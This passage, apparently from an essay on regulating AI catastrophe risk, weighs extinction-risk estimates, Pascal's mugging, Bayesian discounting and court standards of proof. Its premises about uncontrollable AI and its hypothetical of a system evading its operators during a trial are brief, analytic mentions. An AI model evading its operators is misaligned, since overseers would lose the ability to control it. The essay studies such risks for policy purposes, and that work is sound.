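| γ | Best time to run AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
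|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2.4% |

So the risk of extinction that society should accept is one in three or about one in forty, depending on a technical assumption about the value of money. The nine specialists could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which risk is acceptable. The acceptable risk also rises greatly if AI reduces ordinary death rates, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, do not lose their value as people grow richer.

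The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes longer lives the centre of his argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive today and compares them to a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If launching it now has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

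(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 percent. This is a break-even point for a choice between launching now and never launching, and it relies heavily on the cure for ageing. If people could expect 60 years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. It is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low, and typically best to wait a few years if it is higher. The best wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to develop the system quickly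 and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it.

Bostrom also adds imperfect safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The best launch date is then no longer fixed. People should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which is another form of option value. He notes that the tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

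One of his simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The basic model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. If the risk at launch is 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about 2 percentage points. But the world's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of its population. At that rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by little more than half a percentage point.

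Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his models do not imply a particular policy, and in many cases they point to a pause before release. He is more sceptical about pauses in practice, because a pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes, or let computing hardware accumulate so that progress is dangerously sudden when the pause ends. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban, which would remove the option to deploy later that was the reason for waiting.

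The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately sets aside. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder instead weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. In Bostrom's summary of the result, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of surviving AI has fallen to the yearly chance of destruction from those other threats. If that yearly chance of destruction were 0.1 percent, a year's wait would be worthwhile even if it cut a 20 percent risk from AI by only 0.08 percentage points. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But in his model the 62 million deaths in an ordinary year no longer count against waiting, because humanity survives them.

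## Whether larger alleged harms are less likely to be real

The table of Bayes factors used the same prior for every alleged harm. The counsel would doubt the larger claims more from the start, because disasters that kill ten million people are much rarer than leaks that make 400 people ill. Whether a more serious allegation needs stronger evidence depends on how fast the prior falls as the alleged harm grows.

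### Pascal's mugging

Without some discount of this kind, anyone could exploit us by alleging a large enough harm. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation, and even the much smaller number 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the chance that he isn't had millions of zeros after the decimal point, multiplying it by that many deaths would still give an expected loss far greater than five dollars.

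The usual preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. One formal version of it assigns lower priors to hypotheses that take longer computer programs to describe. But a very short program can produce an enormous number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the prior shrinks. In Bostrom's 2009 retelling of the story, the mugger uses a smaller number, offering a quintillion days of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this number was too small to cause the problem, because he was willing to put the chance that the mugger would deliver below one in a quintillion.

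The mugger might also kill those people because you paid him, but Yudkowsky answered that this would offset the threat only if the two possibilities were almost equally likely, and nothing guarantees that they are. Another response is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to do this with small and uncertain risks of disaster, but he thinks agencies shouldn't ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. A cutoff is also easy to evade. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, companies could release a thousand AI systems that each carried a 1 in 50,000 chance of disaster, and the total risk would be about 2 percent.

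The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for refusing to pay. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, because the people affected must far outnumber the person deciding. The prior probability that you are deciding for X people should therefore fall in proportion to X. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a *leverage penalty*. If the mugger doubles the number of lives, the prior halves, so he gains nothing by naming a bigger number and has to offer evidence instead.

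Yudkowsky then imagined the mugger opening a fiery hole in the sky, which that morning you would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. You would still be almost certain that he was lying about the lives, but your expected benefit from handing over the five dollars would now be at least a billion lives, whatever number he had named. Yudkowsky found this state of mind odd, though he knew of no better prior. He worried more about people who would still refuse because they had set their prior so low that no evidence a human could receive would change their minds.

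The leverage penalty gives the counsel little help against the licensing rule. A person chosen at random is very unlikely to make a decision on which ten million lives depend, but the head of licensing is employed to decide about products that affect millions. Her letter of appointment is more than enough evidence to overcome the penalty.

### Rough estimates and the optimizer's curse

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for discounting large estimates because of the errors in them. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. A beer-rating website he cites adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66, to each item's reviews. Under that formula,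 the first restaurant would get 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky applied the same idea to claims about how much good an action will do. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action is usually near zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Someone claims that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. If both follow a bell curve, Bayes's rule averages the two figures, weighting each by 1 over the square of its standard deviation:

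(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

A claim of 1 should then be revised to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the same reasoning applies to alarms, a rough warning of a million deaths deserves less attention than an equally rough warning of a hundred deaths.

This result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, a claim of X would be worth X/2, and larger claims would count for more. The result also depends on the prior being a bell curve. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Steven Kaas (2013) points out that such a prior makes a value ten standard deviations out about 10²² times less likely than an average one. He quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds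 of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. Someone with a bell-curve prior would have dismissed such a large difference as practically impossible.

Kaas also warns against counting the same doubt twice. If the nine specialists already allowed for the rarity of mass death before giving their estimates, the counsel should not discount those estimates for rarity again, and should adjust them only as far as his prior differs from theirs.

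Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) connects Karnofsky's argument with the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the highest of many estimates to be too high even if the estimators are unbiased. Suppose the agency commissions one study on each of ten technologies, and each technology has a true 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each study is equally likely to report 1, 2 or 3 percent, so the studies are right on average. The chance that at least one reports 3 percent is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 percent. If the agency regulates the technology with the highest figure, it will almost certainly be relying on an overestimate.

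The curse is weaker when the real differences between technologies are large compared with the errors in the estimates. But it is a problem for Hopster's advice to focus on the upper end of a range, because the specialist who said 50 percent may be the one who overestimated the most. The lowest of many estimates is probably too low for the same reason. A company that commissions ten safety studies and publishes the most reassuring one will usually understate the danger, even if every study was honest.

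### How fast the prior has to fall

Replying to critics, Karnofsky wrote that the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X "falls faster than X rises". The same comparison determines whether a graver alleged harm needs more evidence. Suppose the prior for a loss of L is k/Lᵃ, where k is a constant and a measures how steeply the prior falls. The action threshold is C/L. When both probabilities are small, the Bayes factor needed is roughly the threshold divided by the prior:

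(C/L) ÷ (k/Lᵃ) = (C/k) × Lᵃ⁻¹

If a is less than 1, a larger loss needs weaker evidence. If a is exactly 1, as under Hanson's leverage penalty, the size of the loss doesn't affect how much evidence is needed. A larger loss needs stronger evidence only if a is greater than 1.

In the earlier table, a loss of 1,000 with a prior of 1 in 100,000 needed a Bayes factor of about 100. Suppose the alleged loss rises to 1,000,000 and the precaution still costs 1.

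| a | Prior for a loss of 1,000,000 | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 3 million | about 3 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 100 |
| 1.5 | about 1 in 3 billion | about 3,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 billion | 100,000 |

The head of licensing had in effect been using the first row, and the counsel wants something like the last. The counsel has to show more than that larger harms are rarer, because in the second row the larger harm is about thirty times less likely than the smaller one and still needs much weaker evidence.

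Evidence can overcome even a very low prior probability. Kaas gives the example of meeting an acquaintance in a foreign country. The odds against a given person there being someone you know may be billions to one, but a few seconds of looking at his face and talking to him are enough to convince you. Nobody knows what evidence would be as convincing about catastrophic AI risk.

Nobody has measured *a* for warnings about technology, and a single value may not fit every size of disaster. A new virus that spreads well enough to kill a thousand people in several countries may well be able to kill a million, so a million deaths need not be a thousand times less likely than a thousand deaths, and *a* could be well below 1 over that range. Killing everyone may be much harder than killing most people, because the last survivors would be on remote islands or in submarines. If only people now alive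 count, going from seven billion deaths to eight billion adds little to the loss but could greatly reduce the probability. The counsel therefore has a better case against warnings of extinction than against warnings of ten million deaths, unless future generations count too.

### Fat tails

Probability can also fall more slowly than loss rises. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that scientists know too little about the structure of the problem to put narrow limits on the possible damage. Even if they update correctly on new evidence, the remaining uncertainty leaves a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme outcomes declines slowly. When *a* is 0.5, for example, losses around 10,000 add about three times as much to the average as losses around 1,000, and the contribution keeps tripling with each tenfold increase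 in loss, without limit. When *a* is 2, each tenfold increase adds only a tenth as much as the one before.

Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, the expected loss can be infinite. He put the burden of proof on economists who calculate costs and benefits as if this kind of uncertainty did not matter. Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. Roughly, the harm from losing income has to grow without limit as people approach having nothing. If either condition is missing, economists can keep using their standard analysis.

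The number of deaths that AI could cause also has a limit. If the agency counts only people now alive, that limit is about eight billion, so the average is finite however fat the tail is. Below the limit, a fat tail still makes the largest disasters contribute the most to the average, as the head of licensing believes they do. Weitzman's reasoning gives her some support, since AI researchers also lack a well-tested model of how much damage is possible. But if researchers don't know how fast the probability falls as disasters get larger, they can't conclude that it falls slowly.

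### When a reassuring argument might be wrong

The counsel might say that he has good arguments for a very low probability. He then has to allow for the chance that those arguments are flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

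P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

Flaws may well be that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all checked papers as carefully as the best journals do. Physicists have also made mistakes when lives depended on their work. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

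The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that collides protons at very high energies. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. That would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below 1,000/6.5 billion, or about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as the collider's had a serious flaw, meeting that limit required the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought that nobody had justified a figure that low.

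*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety analysis of black holes at the collider, gave a much lower figure at an Oxford conference, where he spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The paper objects that when an estimate is this small, a mistake in it is far more likely than the disaster.

Several independent arguments can give more assurance than a single argument that puts the risk even lower. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If they did not keep their charge, black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing,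 independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The collider would then meet the limit even if the chance of disaster after all three failed were as high as 15 percent.

An earlier collider, in New York, had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. Physicists had reasoned that similar natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

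Karnofsky distrusted allowances for error of this kind. In their collider paper, the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues had argued that their method would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold even if there were a 90 percent chance that the method was wrong. In the comments on the GiveWell post, Karnofsky objected that such reasoning can make an aggressive claim look conservative. The mugger could use it too, by pointing out that your reasons for disbelieving him have some chance of being mistaken. Ord answered that a bell-curve prior was the wrong one for such cases.

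Karnofsky is right that we cannot assign the same minimum probability to every imaginable disaster, because, as Yudkowsky notes, the probabilities of all the possibilities would then add up to more than 1. But Ord and colleagues do not need such a minimum. They say that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two dangers cancel. Their correction matters when a plausible mechanism makes one choice more dangerous than the other.

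### Is AI catastrophe a Pascalian claim?

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that this could lead to absurd results when probabilities are tiny, but says the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". The lowest of the nine specialists' estimates is 1 percent. Yudkowsky has complained that people call any high-stakes proposal "Pascal's mugging", when Pascal's wager is fallacious because of its low probability.

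Price's answer is incomplete, because a mugger could also claim a probability of 50 percent. The decision should depend on the probability the agency itself assigns after considering who is making the claim and why. Price reasonably relies on the expertise of the people giving the warning, but in the agency's case thirty-one other experts disagree with them.

Suppose the counsel is 99 percent sure that those thirty-one are right and there is no danger. If they are wrong, he accepts the lowest of the nine estimates, 1 percent. His probability of disaster is then 1 in 10,000 by the formula for flawed arguments. The licensing rule's threshold for a disaster that kills 10 million people is 1 in 500, so he should grant the licence. For a disaster that kills a billion, the threshold is 1 in 50,000, so he should refuse if he is still 99 percent sure. To grant it by the same margin as before, he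 would have to think the larger disaster a hundred times less likely, which is what an a of 1 implies. Engineers and insurers routinely handle probabilities in this range.

Price would ask for far more certainty. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. To get below that, the counsel would have to be 99.999 percent sure that the thirty-one were right. But Price is describing when people should take a danger seriously, and the agency can do that by paying for research long before the danger is probable enough to justify delaying medicines.

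### Extraordinary claims

The counsel's first complaint was that the claim is extraordinary. The saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence makes sense in Bayesian terms, because a claim with a very low prior needs a very large Bayes factor to become believable. But a horrifying claim is not necessarily improbable.

LessWrong user blake8086 (2023) argues in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* that the danger from AI follows from five ordinary premises: AI keeps getting better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give AI human values, resources are finite, and humans could not stop an AI more intelligent than they are. A commenter, Jiro, replied that everyone thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would regard their own claims as extraordinary. Another commenter thought several of the premises were far from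 obvious. Still, doubtful premises can support a substantial probability. If each has an even chance of being true, and they are independent, all five will be true about 3 percent of the time. That figure is the chance of a catastrophe only if the five premises together would make a catastrophe certain.

How extraordinary the claim seems also depends on what it is compared with. Karnofsky compares claims of enormous impact with earlier ones, few of which turned out to be right. Prophecies of the end of the world have a particularly poor record. But Kaas points out that a few failures of similar claims are only moderate evidence against a claim that something has a 10 percent chance of happening. If experts had given ten earlier warnings, each of a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would be a 35 percent chance of no disaster even if the warnings were accurate. Ten failures would therefore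 reduce the odds that such warnings are accurate by only about two-thirds. With fifty accurate warnings, the chance of no disaster would be about half a percent, so fifty failures would be strong evidence for the counsel's scepticism, but he would have to find fifty warnings from people as well qualified as the nine specialists.

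## Whether drastic measures need stronger proof

The counsel's second argument is that a more frightening claim allows a government to do more damage without any more evidence. Suppose the agency accepts the lowest of the nine specialists' estimates, 1 percent. That estimate justifies measures that would kill up to 100,000 people if the feared disaster would kill 10 million, and a hundred times as many if it would kill a billion. If the true probability is only 0.1 percent, the agency could sacrifice 10 million lives in the second case to save an average of one million.

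### When the cost grows with the harm

The action threshold C/L falls as the alleged loss rises, but only if the precaution costs the same each time. Suppose instead that the agency answers bigger threats with heavier measures, and that the cost is always the same fraction c of the loss. The threshold is then cL/L, which equals c however large the loss is. In this example, the costs of the two heavier measures are invented:

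| Feared deaths | Measure chosen | Deaths it causes | Its threshold | Threshold for a one-year review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | One-year review | 20,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 million | Five-year halt | 200,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 billion | Thirty-year ban | 2 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |

This argument combines with the one about priors. If the cost rises in proportion to Lᵇ and the prior falls in proportion to 1/Lᵃ, the Bayes factor needed is proportional to Lᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹. A graver claim then needs stronger evidence whenever a + b is greater than 1. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.75, neither effect alone would raise the standard of evidence, but together they make it between five and six times as high for a claim of a thousand times as much harm.

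The head of licensing can reply that a precaution need not cost more when the harm is more severe. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA spends about the same whether the plague it prevents would have killed a thousand people or a billion. If she asks only for a one-year review, the last column of the table applies, and greater severity still lowers her standard of proof.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous AI abilities from spreading would take more and more government control. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are well known and models with published weights are only months behind the best. A determined government would have to restrict published weights, then license releases, and might end up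 deciding what research people can share. Even then, one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat the controls. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, and whether they would, for example, restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

They give two historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Both are good examples of governments misjudging a technology but weaker examples of controls that keep growing, because Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill to cover people who knowingly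 helped a crime, and the courts and the executive eventually undid the encryption controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan list three marks of an "extraordinary" measure. It acts on harms that people expect but have not demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal process of government. They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these marks it has. The licensing rule acts on harms that have not been demonstrated. It restricts a company that is not directly responsible if the agency fears that terrorists will misuse the system, but not if the agency fears that the company will lose control of it, because the company would then be responsible. The rule does not bypass the normal process of government if a legislature passes it after ordinary debate.

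### Reasons that everyone can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on how burdensome a restriction is. They hold that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs, because a government must be able to justify its use of power to the people it governs. On their view, since reasonable people can reject the estimates of extinction risk, a government should not use those estimates to justify restricting AI.

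In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence asymmetric and place it on those who want restrictions. They think people who use high estimates to justify restrictions must answer the charge that those estimates are inflated. They see no equal need to examine whether the estimates are too low, unless someone starts using low estimates to justify restrictions.

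Tokson replies that the principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and as stated, it would. Reasonable people disagree about whether a minimum wage destroys jobs and whether a particular pesticide harms bees, yet governments legislate on both. Rawls defended a narrower principle. He wanted citizens to rely only on uncontroversial science, but mainly when settling constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. Under that version, a law against publishing AI research might need grounds that no reasonable person disputes, while a required safety test would not.

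Counting only the state's restrictions also leaves out the risk that the company imposes on the public. If the company releases its system, it exposes people to whatever danger there is because it believes the danger is small, a belief that nine competent specialists reject. The counsel can answer that the state would be using force against the company, while the company uses none against anyone. That difference is real, but someone killed in an engineered plague loses far more freedom than a company that has to wait a year.

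The argument still supports a more limited claim, that the more drastic a measure is, the stronger the proof it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that for "lower-stakes" measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, it matters less whether a forecast would satisfy every reasonable person.

### How courts treat grave allegations

Courts have long had to decide whether a graver accusation needs better evidence. Suppose that wrongly accepting an accusation does an amount of harm F, and wrongly rejecting it does an amount M. A court that wants to minimise the average harm should accept the accusation when its probability is above

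F/(F + M).

If wrongly ruling against a defendant is as bad as wrongly ruling for one, the standard of proof is 50 percent, as in most civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the standard is 10/11, or about 91 percent. A graver accusation raises the standard only if it increases the harm of a false conviction by a larger factor than the harm of a false acquittal.

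In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), an Australian husband sought a divorce for adultery. Another man had gone to dances with the wife, driven her home and kissed her. The High Court held that the husband did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, but still dismissed his appeal. Justice Owen Dixon wrote that the evidence needed to satisfy a court depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely it is, and how grave the consequences of accepting it are. The High Court repeated his formula in another adultery case, *Locke v. Locke* (1956). The formula includes both of the counsel's arguments, since unlikelihood concerns the prior probability and the consequences affect F.

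In the House of Lords case *In re H. (Minors)* (1996), a fifteen-year-old girl said that her mother's partner had abused her since she was seven or eight. The local authority sought care orders for the three younger girls in the family based only on this allegation, and continued after a jury acquitted the man. The judge in the care case thought the eldest girl might well be telling the truth, but did not find the abuse proved. Lord Nicholls, whose speech the majority adopted, kept the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. But he added that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, and so the stronger the evidence should be. Fraud, for instance, is usually less likely than negligence.

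In *In re B (Children)* (2008), Baroness Hale denied that this always holds, writing that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". An animal seen in London's Regent's Park is probably a dog if it is on a lawn where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it is next to an open lion enclosure at the zoo. She also denied that grave consequences should raise the standard, because in these cases they are grave either way, since a family may lose a child or a child may stay with an abuser. If F and M are both large, F/(F + M) may still be about one half.

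The lion example is useful to the head of licensing. Disasters that kill millions are rare, but that would matter much less if a test showed that this system had already guided novices through making a dangerous virus.

### Accusations and forecasts

Most of these rulings concern whether somebody did wrong in the past, whereas the nine specialists are making a forecast and accuse nobody. *In re H* involved both kinds of question. The law allowed a care order if a child was "likely" to suffer significant harm, which Lord Nicholls took to mean a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. A more serious danger could therefore justify intervention at a lower probability, even though a more serious allegation about the past generally needed stronger evidence.

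He also required a forecast to rest on proved facts, a condition that favours the counsel. A suspicion of past abuse did not count as a proved fact, because he thought anyone facing a credible accusation would otherwise have to disprove it. The House of Lords refused the care orders by three votes to two.

The dissenting judges would have let unproved allegations count. Lord Lloyd thought it would be "a bizarre result" if a child became harder to protect when the feared injury was more serious. Lord Browne-Wilkinson imagined the people responsible for air-raid warnings in 1940 receiving five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft. No single report would show that a raid was probable, but the five together could justify a warning. He was too cautious, though, in thinking that the reports could not logically add up to proof that enemy aircraft were coming. If each sighting has an independent 20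 percent chance of being an enemy aircraft, the chance that at least one of them is one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

Under the majority's approach, the nine specialists would have to prove some fact, perhaps that the system had evaded its operators during a trial, before the agency could consider how worrying it was. Under Browne-Wilkinson's approach, a warning from nine competent people would itself be evidence of danger.

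In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice drew a similar distinction between committing genocide and failing to prevent it. The judges required fully conclusive evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, and found that it had not. They also required strong evidence that Serbia had failed to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, because this too was a grave accusation about the past, and found that it had failed. But they held that the duty to try to prevent genocide begins once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk.

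Some forecasts need strong proof because of what a government will do with them. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state could commit someone indefinitely to a mental hospital. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatrists might never be able to prove to that standard that a person would be dangerous. The counsel should have the same worry about his own standard. If no specialist could ever meet it, adopting it would amount to deciding never to restrict AI.

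### When gravity makes up for improbability

American free-speech law once allowed a grave enough danger to make up for a low probability. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The prosecution did not have to show that a revolution was close. Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, had upheld the convictions on appeal by asking whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction on speech. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted his test, which is the barge formula with the loss of free speech as the burden B.

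Justice Louis Brandeis had proposed a stricter test in *Whitney v. California* (1927). A danger could justify suppressing speech only if it was serious and so close that nobody would have time to answer the speaker. Fear alone was not enough, he wrote, because "Men feared witches and burnt women." In 1969 the Court adopted a similar rule, which protects even advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

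Brandeis could require that harm be imminent because people can usually answer a dangerous speech before it does much harm. Nobody can answer published model weights that way, so waiting until harm is imminent makes less sense for AI. The counsel can still learn from *Dennis* that when judges believe L is the survival of the state, they have little reason to look closely at P and can easily undervalue what people lose when they become afraid to speak.

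### The one percent doctrine

According to the journalist Ron Suskind, US Vice President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This became known as the one percent doctrine. City Journal's review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* points out that the doctrine, strictly applied, would require America to close its borders because a cargo ship might be carrying a nuclear bomb. The closure could itself kill thousands by increasing poverty around the world.

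The doctrine would justify measures a hundred times as harmful as the action threshold allows. If a bomb would kill 500,000 people, the threshold allows measures that kill up to 5,000 people in response to a 1 percent chance of the attack. The doctrine treats that 1 percent as a certainty, so it would allow measures that kill up to 500,000.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the hardest case for the view that severe threats justify acting on weaker proof. President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

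The head of licensing can say that her formula would have ruled out the Iraq war. If a war would kill 100,000 people and was certain to prevent a bomb from killing 500,000, the formula would require at least a 20 percent chance that the bomb would otherwise be used. United Nations inspectors were also at work in Iraq until days before the invasion, and inspections were a far less harmful way to learn more. Sunstein adds that a long war may create more terrorists, which would reduce its value as a precaution even if the threat was real.

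But her reply relies on a death toll that nobody knew in advance. An official who expected the war to cost 5,000 lives would have calculated a threshold of 1 percent and might have gone ahead. Officials who favour a war can easily underestimate what it will cost, and they often control the secret evidence for the threat. A high standard of proof for drastic measures gives some protection against misjudging either the cost or the threat, which seems a better reason for it than the size of the threat alone.

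### What failed warnings show

Many other predictions of catastrophe have failed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer people, and food production grew much faster than he expected. Fear of overpopulation also encouraged some drastic policies. In the mid-1970s, India's government sterilised more than six million people in one year, many of them under pressure.

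A prediction can also fail because people believed it and acted. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the gases that destroy the ozone layer, so the worst forecasts of ozone loss never came true. The year 2000 computer bug is harder to classify. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and few serious failures followed, but countries that had done much less also had few. Anyone who acts on small probabilities should expect most alarms to be false, as the orchard owner does.

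The track record of extinction warnings is also hard to interpret, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Imagine many planets that have each received ten warnings of extinction. On half of them, every warning described a real 10 percent risk, so about 35 percent of those planets survive. On the other half, the warnings were baseless and every planet survives. Historians on all the surviving planets report that none of the ten warnings came true. Some people conclude that this record is no evidence of whether the warnings were sound. Others reply that survival is evidence, because a planet was nearly three times as likely to survive if its warnings were baseless.

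The counsel can avoid this dispute if it relies on disasters that people would survive. The famine Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of survivors, so its absence is good evidence that his methods were poor. If earlier warnings of extinction had been sound, there would probably also have been some disasters that nearly killed everyone.

He can apply this to AI only as far as the nine specialists resemble the earlier forecasters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Ehrlich's errors about harvests are weak evidence about a kind of machine that did not exist when he wrote. The consequences of acting on failed warnings are easier to compare. The year 2000 repairs may have wasted a great deal of money, while the sterilisations and the invasion of Iraq did irreversible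 harm.

### A standard for each measure

The best reply to the counsel is to set a separate standard of proof for each measure. Cheap, easily reversed measures would need little evidence, and drastic ones would need much more. The Children Act 1989, the English law behind *In re H*, works this way. A court may order an assessment of a child if there is "reasonable cause to suspect" harm. An emergency protection order requires reasonable cause to believe that the child is likely to suffer harm, and a full care order requires proof. Lord Lloyd disagreed with the majority about the proof needed for a care order, but he agreed that the early stages require little evidence and the later ones much more.

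The AI agency could set its standards with the formula for partly effective precautions, C/(eL). Suppose the feared disaster would kill 10 million people. The one-year review has the same figures as before, and the other costs and effects below are invented.

| Measure | Lives it costs | Share of the danger it removes | Threshold if it is the only option | Threshold for choosing it over the measure above |
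|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | |
| Three-month review | 5,000 | 5% | 1% | about 1% |
| One-year review | 20,000 | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Thirty-year ban | 2 million | 80% | 25% | about 28% |

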